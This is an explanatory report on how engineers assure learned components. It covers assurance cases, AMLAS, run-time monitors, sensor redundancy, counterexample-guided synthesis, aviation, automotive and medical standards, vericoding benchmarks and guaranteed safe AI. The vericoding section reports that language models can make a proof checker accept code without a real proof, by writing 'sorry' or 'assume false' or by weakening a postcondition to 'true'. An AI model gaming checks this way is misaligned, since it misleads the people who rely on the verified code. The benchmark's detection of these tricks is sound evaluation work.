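A team can fail to think of a defeater that exists. Rushby accepts that certainty is unattainable, and recommends that reviewers with different points of view challenge the case and that the engineers record each challenge and their answer to it.

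Rushby and Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, developed these ideas into a method called Assurance 2.0. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) write that steps in the argument should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Early drafts may contain inductive steps, but the engineers mark each one with a claim that something is missing. They can also ask a separate team to write a countercase arguing that the main claim is false.

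Bloomfield and Rushby also want engineers to ask whether they would have seen the same evidence if the claim were false. One measure they recommend, for evidence E and claim C, is

[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

Here P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. For example, a detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000 has a 74% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss, while one that misses 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance, which gives a measure of about 0.87. But if the engineers took the list of encounters from the detector's own reports, which leave out everyone it missed, both probabilities would be 100% and the measure would be 0. In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby advise rough judgements such as "high" or "low" instead of numbers, but engineers still compare the same two probabilities.

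### How much confidence the case deserves

When a reasoning step is deductive, the doubt about its conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about its premises. If the engineers are certain of the proof, 99.9% confident of claim 3, 97% of claim 4, 99% of claim 5 and 98% of claim 6, their doubts add up to 6.1%, so they can be at least 93.9% confident of claim 1. Multiplying the four figures gives 94.0%, but that calculation is valid only if the claims are independent.

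The arithmetic is easier to defend than the numbers that go into it. Rushby reports that Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in a whole case and could make every one give implausible results. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI models, also reports practitioners' doubts about absolute figures. Rushby says the final decision to accept a case is a purely human judgement.

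A probability model can still explain how anyone justifies relying on software whose required reliability is beyond the reach of testing. If a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n without failing is only about 50%, according to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. But engineers do know other things about an airliner's software. Let f be their confidence that it contains no faults at all, and p the probability that it fails on any one use if it does contain faults. Rushby writes the probability of n uses without a failure as

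f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^n

If f is 0.9, this is at least 90% however large n is. Proofs and careful development can raise f, but no realistic number of test hours could do so alone. The figure for f is a judgement, though history gives it some support. Rushby knew of no civil aircraft that had suffered a catastrophic failure because of software developed to aviation's strictest level. As far as he knew, the software behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes met its requirements, and the requirements were at fault.

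For the detector, f is practically zero because its engineers expect it to make mistakes, so the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of 100,000 encounters without a miss is about 1 in 22,000. The formula therefore can't justify trust in the detector as it does for proved code, and the detector's engineers have to support claim 4 in some other way.

### AMLAS

A method for building that part of the case comes from Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. They work at the University of York, and their method covers models that engineers train on labelled examples before putting them into use. It has six stages, which run alongside development. For the car, the engineers would have to do the following:

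1. Scoping: establish what the detector does in the car and which hazards it could contribute to.
2. Requirements: turn those hazards into targets for performance and robustness. The stopping-distance calculation, for example, is the reason the detector must report people from 30 m.
3. Data: show that the training and test pictures suit these targets, for instance by including people with umbrellas at dusk.
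4. Learning: justify the choice of model and how they trained it.
5. Verification: test the trained model against the targets on data that its developers did not use.
6. Deployment: show that the detector still meets the targets when it runs in the car, with the car's own camera and computer.

Each stage has a pattern for its part of the argument, and engineers fill in the pattern with their own claims and evidence. The whole process produces 34 items of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a learned pedestrian detector in an automatic emergency brake, much like the one in the braking car.

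In the small case above, only one test supported claim 4. AMLAS adds reasons to believe the test was the right one, which addresses doubts that more test encounters would not. For example, if the test pictures contain nobody in a wheelchair, an engineer working through stage 3 may notice. But the reasoning remains inductive, and the work lowers the detector's miss rate only if the engineers find a weakness and correct it.

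Hawkins and Rushby disagree about where some of this evidence belongs. Hawkins keeps a "risk argument" about the hazards separate from "confidence arguments" about matters such as staff competence, so that readers can find the main reasoning. Rushby finds such cases easier to read but sees no way to tell how much the confidence arguments add, and he fears that engineers will keep adding them just in case. A reasonable test is whether a claim answers a particular doubt. For example, the claim that the people who labelled the pictures worked in pairs helps to answer the doubt that one labeller might overlook a pedestrian.

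### Run-time monitors

Engineers can also limit the damage a learned component can do by adding a run-time monitor, a separate mechanism that checks the component during operation and overrides it when a stated condition fails. Rushby mentions surrounding less trustworthy parts with highly trustworthy monitors as one way to tolerate faults in those parts, and Koopman and Wagner recommended the same for autonomous vehicles.

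Suppose the engineers replace the hand-written brake controller with a network that has learned to brake as smoothly as a good driver. Nobody can prove much about the network, so they add a few lines after it:

```
command := output of the network
if reported and distance <= 2 * speed then
    command := 1
```

Distance is in metres and speed is in metres per second, so the condition holds when the detector reports a pedestrian in the car's path less than two seconds away. Another line, omitted here, keeps the brakes fully on until the car stops.

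The postcondition is that the command is 1 whenever the condition holds. If the condition holds, the last line sets the command to 1, and if it doesn't, there is nothing to prove. This proof holds whatever numbers the network contains. Two seconds is also long enough, because at v metres per second the car needs 0.5v + v²/12 metres to stop on a dry road, which is less than 2v for every speed below 18 metres per second.

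The monitor would not have saved the man with the umbrella. It gets both the pedestrian report and the distance from the detector, so when the detector misses him, its braking condition is false and the network's command goes through. The monitor also brakes hard if the detector reports a pedestrian on an empty road.

A second program that checks the camera images for anything the detector missed might catch some of the network's mistakes, but it can't find a person who doesn't show in the image because low sun has dazzled the camera. A monitor can instead check the conditions under which the case is valid and slow the car when mud covers the lens. Some of these conditions are hard to check in time. For example, the car can measure how well its tyres grip only by braking.

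### A second detector

Radar does not depend on light, so it can find some people whom the camera misses. Suppose the camera's detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and the radar misses 1 in 1,000, and the car brakes if either reports someone. The probability that both miss the same person is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(radar misses, given that the camera misses)

If the two are independent, the last factor is simply the radar's usual rate of 1 in 1,000. But some situations are hard for both, such as a child stepping out from behind a van that hides her from camera and radar alike. The radar might then miss 1 in 10 of the people whom the camera misses. In 10 million encounters, this would give:

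| | Independent | Radar misses 1 in 10 of those the camera misses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera misses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Radar misses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Both miss | 1 | 100 |
| Joint miss rate | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |

In a fleet of 10,000 cars that each meet ten pedestrians a day, both sensors would miss the same person about once every hundred days in one case and once a day in the other. Each sensor's miss rate is the same in both columns, so engineers who test the sensors separately can't tell which column describes their car. If the radar missed everyone the camera missed, it would add nothing, and the joint miss rate would be 1 in 10,000.

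To measure the joint miss rate, the engineers have to record both sensors on the same encounters, along with a separate record of who was there. They can support the weaker figure fairly quickly. By the 3/n bound, 300,000 encounters without a joint miss show with 95% confidence that the joint rate is no worse than 1 in 100,000. Showing 1 in 10 million takes 30 million such encounters, or 300 days of driving for the whole fleet. Engineers who instead multiply the two sensors' separate miss rates are assuming that the misses are independent, and in an assurance case they would have to state that assumption as a claim and defend it.

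As with failure rates, the way to combine confidence in several claims depends on how independent and diverse the claims are. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* therefore offers different calculations for different degrees of each.

Even the weaker figure, a joint rate of 1 in 100,000 in claim 4, lowers the bound in claim 1 from 2 to 1.1 encounters in 10,000. Nearly all of the new bound comes from the brakes, so a third detector would hardly help. But the second detector adds needless braking, because the car now brakes whenever either sensor raises a false alarm.

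### Methods that alternate learning and proof

Engineers can also alternate between induction and deduction to build a single component. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a learner proposes a program that fits the examples it has. A solver (a program that searches for proofs) then either proves that the proposed program meets its specification or returns a counterexample. The learner adds the counterexample to its examples and tries again.

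The computer scientist Sanjit Seshia calls the wider approach "sciduction", for structure-constrained induction and deduction. *Sciduction* (Seshia, 2012) describes three parts: a learner, a deductive engine, and a structure hypothesis, which restricts the form the answer may take. Without this restriction, too many programs would fit any set of examples.

The two-second rule in the monitor gives a small example. The engineers want to know how late the monitor can step in. Their structure hypothesis is that it should brake when the pedestrian is c seconds away, with c between 1 and 2 in steps of 0.05. The specification is that the car must have enough distance to stop at every speed up to 15 metres per second. The learner always proposes the smallest c that fits its examples, and it starts with one example, a car at 6 metres per second, which needs 6 m to stop:

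| Round | Learner proposes | Solver replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 seconds | Fails at 12 m/s: the car needs 18 m and has 12 m |
| 2 | 1.50 seconds | Fails at 15 m/s: the car needs 26.25 m and has 22.5 m |
| 3 | 1.75 seconds | Proved for every speed up to 15 m/s |

The learner generalised from three speeds, which is induction, but the final result doesn't depend on that step. The solver proved the result from the formula for stopping distance, and the proof would hold even if somebody had guessed 1.75. A bad learner would only have needed more rounds. The result does still depend on the domain assumptions. On a wet road the car needs 45 m, or three seconds of travel, to stop from 15 metres per second, so no rule of the permitted form works. Because 1.75 seconds leaves no room to spare at the top speed, engineers in practice would add a margin to the specification.

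Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, study when such a search ends. It always ends if there are finitely many candidates. In the example, c has 21 possible values, and each counterexample eliminates at least one. If c could be any number, the search might never end. The solver might return 14 metres per second, then 14.5, then 14.75, and so on, and the learner would propose about 1.67, 1.71 and 1.73 seconds, getting ever closer to 1.75 without reaching it.

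Jha and Seshia compare solvers that return different kinds of counterexample when the set of candidates is infinite. A learner that always receives the smallest counterexample can learn no more than one that receives arbitrary counterexamples, whether or not memory is limited. They also consider a learner that receives only counterexamples no larger than the correct examples it has already seen. This learner can learn less than the others when memory is unlimited, but when memory is limited it can learn some programs that they can't, which Jha and Seshia call contrary to intuition.

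Seshia applies the approach to controllers that switch between modes. The learner has to find the conditions for switching, and Seshia restricts each condition to upper and lower limits on quantities such as speed.

The controller can also be a neural network. The learner then proposes both the network and a safety certificate, a set of situations that serves as a loop invariant. The set must include every starting situation and no collisions, and the network's action in any situation in the set must lead to a situation that is also in the set. If a verifier proves all this, the car never leaves the set and so never collides, as long as the equations describing its motion are right. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the learner adjusts the network or the set and tries again.

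This method needs a specification that the solver can check. Jha and Seshia give that as a main difference from ordinary machine learning, which also tolerates some wrong answers and wrong labels. For the smooth-braking network, the engineers can write down what counts as a collision. For the pedestrian detector, they would have to replace the solver with a person, who could point out the detector's mistakes only in the pictures she saw.

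## What do standards and regulators accept as evidence?

In aviation, road vehicles and medicine, the evidence about hand-written code consists mostly of tests and documentation of the development process. For learned components, standards and regulators also call for statistical evidence about data and performance. None of the three fields requires mathematical proof, although standards for aviation and road vehicles allow it.

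| | Hand-written code | Learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Each line traces to a requirement, and tests cover it; proof may replace some tests | Data that represent the conditions of use, and measured performance on new data (rules still in draft) |
| Road vehicles | Methods that get stricter as the risk rises | A search for dangerous situations, targets that the carmaker sets, and an argument that the result is safe |
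| Medicine | Documented design, risk analysis and tests | Accuracy on the patients the device is for, and sometimes a pre-agreed plan for updates |

### Tracing every line of aircraft software

DO-178C is the main guidance for software on civil aircraft. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published the same text as ED-12C. American and European aviation authorities accept it as one way to comply with their rules. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D, none of which sets a target failure rate.

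Developers break each system requirement down into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then into low-level requirements, from which a programmer can write code directly. If the car's run-time monitor had to meet DO-178C, a high-level requirement might be "brake fully when a reported pedestrian is no more than two seconds away". The low-level requirement would be to set the command to 1 if "reported" is true and the distance is at most twice the speed. Developers record the links from system requirements down to code and back up again, so that they can find requirements that haven't been implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

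Engineers then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. The monitor's decision has two conditions, that the detector has reported a pedestrian and that the pedestrian is near:

| Level | What the tests must exercise | Tests for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| C | Every statement | Reported and near |
| B | Also both outcomes of every decision | Add one case in which the monitor does not step in |
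| A | Also each condition changing the outcome by itself | Reported and near; reported but far; near but not reported |

Coverage shows whether the tests left out any code. It does not show that the requirements are right.

DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C, lets developers replace reviews and some tests with proof. The requirement must be written in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and the developers must state and justify their assumptions. One tool in the neural-network verification competition gives "high-confidence but unsound" answers, which would not qualify. Developers who replace tests with proof must also show in some other way that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. They still run tests on the aircraft's computer, because a proof about source code does not cover the hardware. Airbus replaced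 some unit tests with proofs for the A380 before DO-333 existed.

Neither document works well for trained weights. The code that runs a network is a short set of loops that multiply, add and compare. One picture may be enough to execute every statement, so a detector that misses half of all pedestrians could have perfect statement coverage. Programmers can trace every line of this code to a requirement, but the network's behaviour depends on millions of weights, and no requirement explains why any one of them has the value it has. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation by the committee writing a planned standard for learned components, identifies this as a gap in current certification, stating that the low-level design that the machine develops is "not directly traceable to functional needs".

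DO-333 needs a formal requirement, which engineers can write for some properties of a collision-avoidance network but not for "report every pedestrian".

### Data in place of low-level requirements

In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, Banks and Ashmore (2019), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, propose treating the training data as an abstract form of the low-level requirements. They adapt DO-178C's seven checks for low-level requirements into nine checks for data. For example, low-level requirements must be accurate and consistent, so the data must have correct values and labels and must not contradict themselves. Low-level requirements must also comply with the high-level ones, so there must be enough data, covering both normal and abnormal conditions.

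One example is an unmanned aircraft that must detect when it has landed on a rough strip, where a switch triggered by weight on the wheels would not work. A network uses the aircraft's acceleration, height and airspeed to classify it as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. A very smooth landing in the wet can produce almost the same readings as flight, because reflections can mislead the laser that measures height. The data then contain nearly identical inputs with different labels. A reviewer could find such a contradiction in written requirements by reading them, but engineers need statistical analysis to find it in the data, and they may have to add a sensor to resolve it.

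The data should also include readings from failed sensors, such as a height of 100 feet when everything else indicates a landing. Banks and Ashmore call their nine checks a bare minimum. Passing all nine would not show that the network has learned the right behaviour from the data.

### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a similar idea into a framework called learning assurance. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes it as adapting the principles of development assurance, the approach behind DO-178C, to learning. The process, set out in EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), is shaped like a W instead of a V. In the first half, developers define requirements, prepare data and plan the training, then check the trained model. In the second half, they implement the model for the aircraft's computer and check that version, because a model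 can change when engineers compress it to fit a smaller computer. An independent check of the data and training follows.

The data requirements start from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the component is supposed to work, such as certain altitudes, light and weather. Developers have to show that their data represent those conditions. EASA also expects controls on how they collect, select and label the data. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) notes that EASA specifies some properties of the operational design domain but gives developers no guidance on the format or method for defining it.

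The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning also asks for quantified bounds on generalisation, meaning how much worse a model may do on new data. Suppose a model gets a share e of n independent test pictures wrong. With 95% confidence, its error rate on new pictures from the same source is at most

e + √(ln 20 / 2n)

For 10,000 test pictures, the added margin is about 1.2 percentage points. A simple bound from the training pictures has to be looser, because training fits the model to those pictures. With M possible models, the margin becomes √((ln M + ln 20) / 2n). A network with a million weights of 8 bits each is one of 2^8,000,000 possible networks, so ln M is about 5.5 million. Even with a million training pictures, the margin is about 167 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Researchers have found tighter bounds for some networks,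 but a separate test set is usually much more informative. Neither formula accounts for distribution shift.

Learning assurance therefore calls for both a documented process and statistical evidence, but it is not yet binding. EASA published its first proposed rules on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also consulted on a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and systems that operate without a person present.

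### ED-324/ARP6983

In 2019, the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE began work on a standard, named ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, that would give developers a recognised way to meet such rules. The draft covers only models that engineers train on labelled examples and then leave unchanged in use. It also excludes software above level C, so it does not cover components whose failure could cause a fatal crash. Level C failures may injure people but should not kill them.

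SAE International and EUROCAE describe the approach as "performance-based". They equate safety in machine learning with meeting thresholds and accepting some errors, yet they also say that a deployed model is either correct or incorrect. These statements are compatible if "correct" means meeting the thresholds. If the requirement allows 1 miss in 100, a model that misses 1 in 200 is correct, even though each miss is a mistake. It is therefore especially important who chooses the threshold and why.

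The standard is late and still in draft. SAE's first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a later date, the third quarter of 2026, and its working group page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as due on 31 December 2026. EASA's 2025 proposal already refers to the draft, but developers cannot yet show compliance with a finished standard.

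### Cars that are unsafe without a fault

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronic systems. Carmakers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver could prevent harm. The ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest (the reverse of the aviation order). At level D, the usual target for random hardware failures is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. For software mistakes, the standard lists development and testing methods, recommended more or less strongly depending on the level, instead of setting a target failure rate. Formal verification is among the methods recommended for the stricter levels, but a carmaker can use others.

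The detector can miss the man with the umbrella even when the hardware works and the code does what its programmers intended. ISO 26262 does not cover this case because it addresses hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers it under the name "safety of the intended functionality". The standard addresses hazards caused by incomplete specifications, the limits of sensors and algorithms, and foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car usually brakes by itself.

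Engineers following ISO 21448 sort situations by whether they are dangerous and whether they are known. If they know that the detector misses people with umbrellas at dusk, they can improve it or restrict its use, and then test the result. They also have to look for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of, for example with long road trials and varied simulations. A preliminary version of the standard from 2019 called the evaluation of known situations verification and the search for unknown ones validation.

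The carmaker also sets a criterion for acceptable risk, such as causing no more injuries per kilometre than human drivers, and works out how much testing would support the claim that the car meets it. The test results are statistical evidence. ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe one rate for all cars, so two carmakers could choose different criteria and both comply, provided each can justify its choice.

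ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. It is a "publicly available specification", a form that ISO uses when a subject is urgent or not yet ready for a full international standard. The specification treats a wrong output from a working model as a cause of danger, alongside hardware failures and development mistakes. It adds requirements for the whole life of a dataset, from deciding what the data must contain to finding gaps in them, and it calls for monitoring after release. It sets no general pass mark for accuracy, but the carmaker must make an assurance argument that the AI component is acceptably safe.

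### Medical devices and planned updates

The US regulator, the FDA, requires makers of medical devices to do both verification and validation. Since February 2026, it has based its quality rules on the international standard ISO 13485. For hand-written software, makers supply documents such as a risk analysis, requirements and test results, but they do not have to prove that the code is correct.

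For software that makes or supports a diagnosis, guidance that the FDA adopted in 2017 divides clinical evaluation into three parts. Applied to hasCancer, the classifier for radiology images, they are:

- Valid clinical association: do the signs that the software looks for really accompany cancer?
- Analytical validation: does the software process scans accurately and reliably?
- Clinical validation: do its answers serve their purpose for the intended patients, in the setting where doctors will use them?

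The second part, despite its name, includes much of what an engineer would call verification. The third needs evidence from patients or their records. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a specialist reading them. The maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. The device correctly classified about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and about 90% of the others.

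Many devices need less evidence. A maker can often get clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, sometimes by testing it on old scans with known diagnoses. Such a test can measure accuracy, but not whether patients do better.

Updates are especially difficult to handle because retraining produces a new model. A device maker normally needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, so that the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new application. In non-binding guidance on these plans for AI, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA recommends that a plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an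 assessment of their benefits and risks.

The maker of hasCancer might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. In the protocol, the maker would state where the new scans will come from, how it will retrain the model, and which results the new version must achieve on a separate test set. If the new version falls short, the maker cannot release it under the plan.

Comparing each update only with the previous version can let small permitted losses add up. Suppose the authorised version finds 90% of cancers, and the rule allows each update to be up to 2 percentage points worse than the version before it. After five updates, the device could find only 80% without breaking the rule. Statisticians call this "bio-creep". Comparing every version with the original as well would prevent it. The maker also needs fresh test scans from time to time, because choosing among versions by their scores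 on the same scans turns the test set into a tuning set.

### The dispute over process evidence

Critics object that a record of the development process does not show that a system is correct or fit for use. The US National Research Council made this argument in the 2007 investigation that attributed few fatal accidents to coding bugs. The council considered a rigorous process necessary, but also wanted developers to state what their software achieves and provide direct evidence for it. Even when a team traces every line of code to a requirement, the requirement can be wrong, as were requirements behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

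Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the European Commission has recognised a first standard in support of the EU's AI Act, EN 18286, on quality management. Companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. The presumption concerns a company's processes and is not evidence that its detector finds pedestrians. The Act has a separate requirement for accuracy.

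Defenders of process evidence reply that some claims can't be supported without it. No feasible test can show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, so confidence has to come partly from how people wrote and checked it. Aviation's safety record under DO-178C and its predecessors suggests that this works, though it can't show which of the many objectives contributed. Process evidence is also needed when a claim about a product depends on its history. For example, the only way to know that developers never trained a model on its test pictures is to examine how they handled the pictures.

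This defence is much weaker for learned components, because aviation built its record with hand-written code. Nobody has decades of experience to show that good data management and careful training produce models that almost never fail. The ED-324 committee says it stopped at level C because of uncertainty about the new technology. Developers might use a hand-written monitor to restrict a learned component whose failure could kill people, but Banks and Ashmore warn that such restrictions could cancel the benefits of using machine learning.

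## Can proof cover what a general-purpose AI model does?

Proof can cover many of the programs that a general-purpose AI model writes, but hardly any of the effects of its answers and actions on people. People use a general-purpose model for tasks its developers never listed. For example, a language model may write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs. A program has an exact meaning, so a machine can check a proof about it no matter who wrote the program. A proof about effects also needs a mathematical description of the world, and only observation can support that description. Instead of proof, OpenAI has begun to offer safety cases that depend mainly on tests and human judgement.

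### Code that comes with a proof

Nobody can prove that a language model always writes correct code. But a model can supply a proof with each program, and a proof checker can reject the program if any step of the proof is wrong. The checker works without any information about the model. The model learned to program by induction from examples, but the argument that each program meets its specification is deductive.

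*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) calls this way of working "vericoding" and contrasts it with "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in everyday language and gets code that may contain bugs. The benchmark has 12,504 formal specifications written in Dafny, Lean or Verus, which adds proofs to the programming language Rust. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean whoever writes the proof has to guide it.

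One task is to add two binary numbers, each stored as a list of digits with the ones digit first. The precondition is that every digit is 0 or 1. The postcondition is that the answer also contains only 0s and 1s and that its value is the sum of the two inputs. Given [1, 1] (three) and [1] (one), a correct program could return [0, 0, 1] (four).

Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models from 2025 five attempts at most tasks and passed on the checker's error messages after each failure:

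| Language | Tasks | Best single model | At least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The checker identifies which attempts succeed, so the last column shows what a team could achieve by paying for all nine models. With ordinary code, an engineer who collected nine programs would still have to find out which of them works.

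Part of the difference between Dafny and Verus comes from how they treat numbers. Dafny uses mathematical numbers, which have no size limit, while a Verus proof must also show that no result is too large for the computer to store, which was Hoare's concern with his toy computer. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models did worst in Lean because their training in that language came mostly from mathematics. All nine models together solved only 7.6% of 603 Lean tasks written as Hoare triples, using a feature that was new at the time.

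The models did better when they only had to add a proof to an existing program. On an older set of 782 Dafny programs, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later, and for 96.8% of the programs, at least one model succeeded. Newer models probably do better on all these tasks. But most of the benchmark's problems take fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer solutions failed more often. Language models already write much larger programs without proofs. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, work that would have taken human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks.

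A model can also produce output that passes the checker without a real proof. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. In Dafny, a model can write "assume false", and since anything follows from a false premise, the checker then accepts whatever comes next. Bursuc and colleagues rejected programs that used such tricks, and they prevented the models from replacing a postcondition with "true". Anyone who relies on a model's proof has to make the same checks, because if the model could change the theorem, the proof may not establish the intended property.

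### When the specification is wrong

A model can prove the required theorem about a program that doesn't do what was intended. In one of the harder tasks, the model has to write the insert and remove operations for a heap, a structure that stores items and returns them in order, and prove that removing everything produces a sorted list. Taken alone, that condition would also hold if the insert operation threw every item away, since an empty list counts as sorted. The same weakness let "command := 0" pass as a brake controller.

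Bursuc and colleagues measured how often something like this happened by reading roughly 120 successful solutions, five for each language and each source of tasks. Language models had translated many of the specifications from one language to another, and a second model had compared each translation with the original. Even so, about 15% of the specifications were poor translations, and another 9% were too weak. In about a quarter of the solutions inspected, therefore, the model had proved something other than what the task's designers intended.

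That fraction isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, because the sample gave small sources as much weight as large ones. It also covers only tasks that the models solved, and weak specifications are easier to satisfy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 specifications are too weak, and models solve 90% of the tasks with weak specifications but only 30% of the rest. They then solve 90 tasks with weak specifications and 270 with sound ones, so weak specifications make up a quarter of the proved programs but only a tenth of the benchmark. A team that keeps every program that passes the checker will collect a disproportionate share of weak specifications for the same reason.

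In another experiment, Bursuc and colleagues added a plain-language description of each program's purpose, but success rates did not improve significantly. This is not very surprising, because the checker compares a program only with its formal specification. A description might have helped a model detect errors in the specification, but detecting them would not have raised its success rate.

In practice there may be no formal specification to begin with. *VERINA* (2025) tests whether models can write the specification, code and proof for 189 programming problems in Lean. A model that writes all three can make its proof easier by writing a weaker specification. Only someone who knows what the program is for can then tell whether the specification is right.

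Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's research agency ARIA. She expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit. Her programme is funding tools to help them, for instance by showing edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the heap, such a tool might show the user that a program that discards everything satisfies the specification, and prompt the user to decide whether that is acceptable.

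Another method would be to write several candidate specifications and search for inputs on which they differ. Two versions of next_date, one for the Gregorian calendar and one for the older Julian calendar, both give 1 March as the day after 28 February 2023, so asking the customer about that date would not help choose between them. For 28 February 1900, the Gregorian version gives 1 March and the Julian version gives 29 February. A solver can find that date by deduction, and the customer's answer then rules out one of the calendars. Ten yes-or-no questions could in principle separate 1,024 candidates. But if the customer wanted the Hebrew calendar and nobody had proposed it, questions about the other candidates might not reveal this.

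Some specifications, such as a limit on acceptable risk, affect people who never see them. No proof can settle what that limit should be, and Ammann wants the people who bear the risk to have a say in it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Many of the harms that people fear from AI occur outside the computer. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending proof to these as well. Their guarantee has three components:

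- A world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's surroundings behave and respond to it.
- A safety specification, which states what must or must not happen.
- A verifier, which shows that the system satisfies the safety specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee can be a proof that harm never occurs in the world model, or a bound on the probability of harm. It has the form D, S ⊢ R, where the world model serves as the domain assumptions D and S describes what the AI system does. The terms overlap, because a "safety specification" about events in the world, such as "nobody gets hurt", is the requirement R in Zave and Jackson's scheme, not the specification S.

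The verifier's step is deductive, but the world model is a premise that people have to support by observation. If ε is the probability of harm according to the world model, and δ is the probability that the world model is wrong in some way that matters, then the overall probability of harm is at most ε + δ. Suppose the verifier proves that ε is no more than one in a million, and the engineers estimate δ at 1%. Their bound is 1.0001%. If they proved a limit on ε that was a thousand times smaller, the bound would still be about 1%.

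Dalrymple and colleagues suggest reducing δ by making the world model overapproximate where feasible, meaning that it should allow for more than is likely to happen. Under D in the braking calculation, the car could lose at least 6 metres per second of speed every second, which was false in the rain. The engineers could instead assume a loss of only 1 metre per second every second, which should cover most ice. The car then needs 0.5v + v²/2 metres to stop from speed v. To stop within the 30 m at which the detector reports a pedestrian, it has to stay below about 7.2 metres per second, or 26 km/h, on every road and in all weather. This premise is much safer, but it makes the car too slow for most buyers.

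For more complicated surroundings, engineers would probably have to learn the world model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that a system keeps refining as it acts and that engineers can analyse formally. It cites research on learning such models with a measurable error. A measured error is less useful the longer the guarantee must last. Suppose the model's probabilities for what happens next are never off by more than 0.001. Over n steps, its probability of a collision can be off by as much as 0.001 × n. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds, and by then the error could be as large as 1, so the bound rules nothing out. The figure of 0.001 also has to hold in every situation the system can reach, but engineers can measure the error only in situations they have seen.

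In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews 163 works on the subject and warns that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe. One reason is that planners choose among predictions, so they can select one that is wrong. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans and picks the one its world model rates safest. If the model rates 999 plans correctly but gives the best rating to a dangerous one, it is 99.9% accurate, yet the planner will always pick the dangerous plan. A verifier that used the same world model would approve the choice.

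### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that researchers will not obtain strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a prover could work from. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the initial state of the world, and nobody could collect enough.

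This is Fetzer's objection applied to a larger system. It is stronger here because the human body and an economy, unlike computers, were not built to match a formal description.

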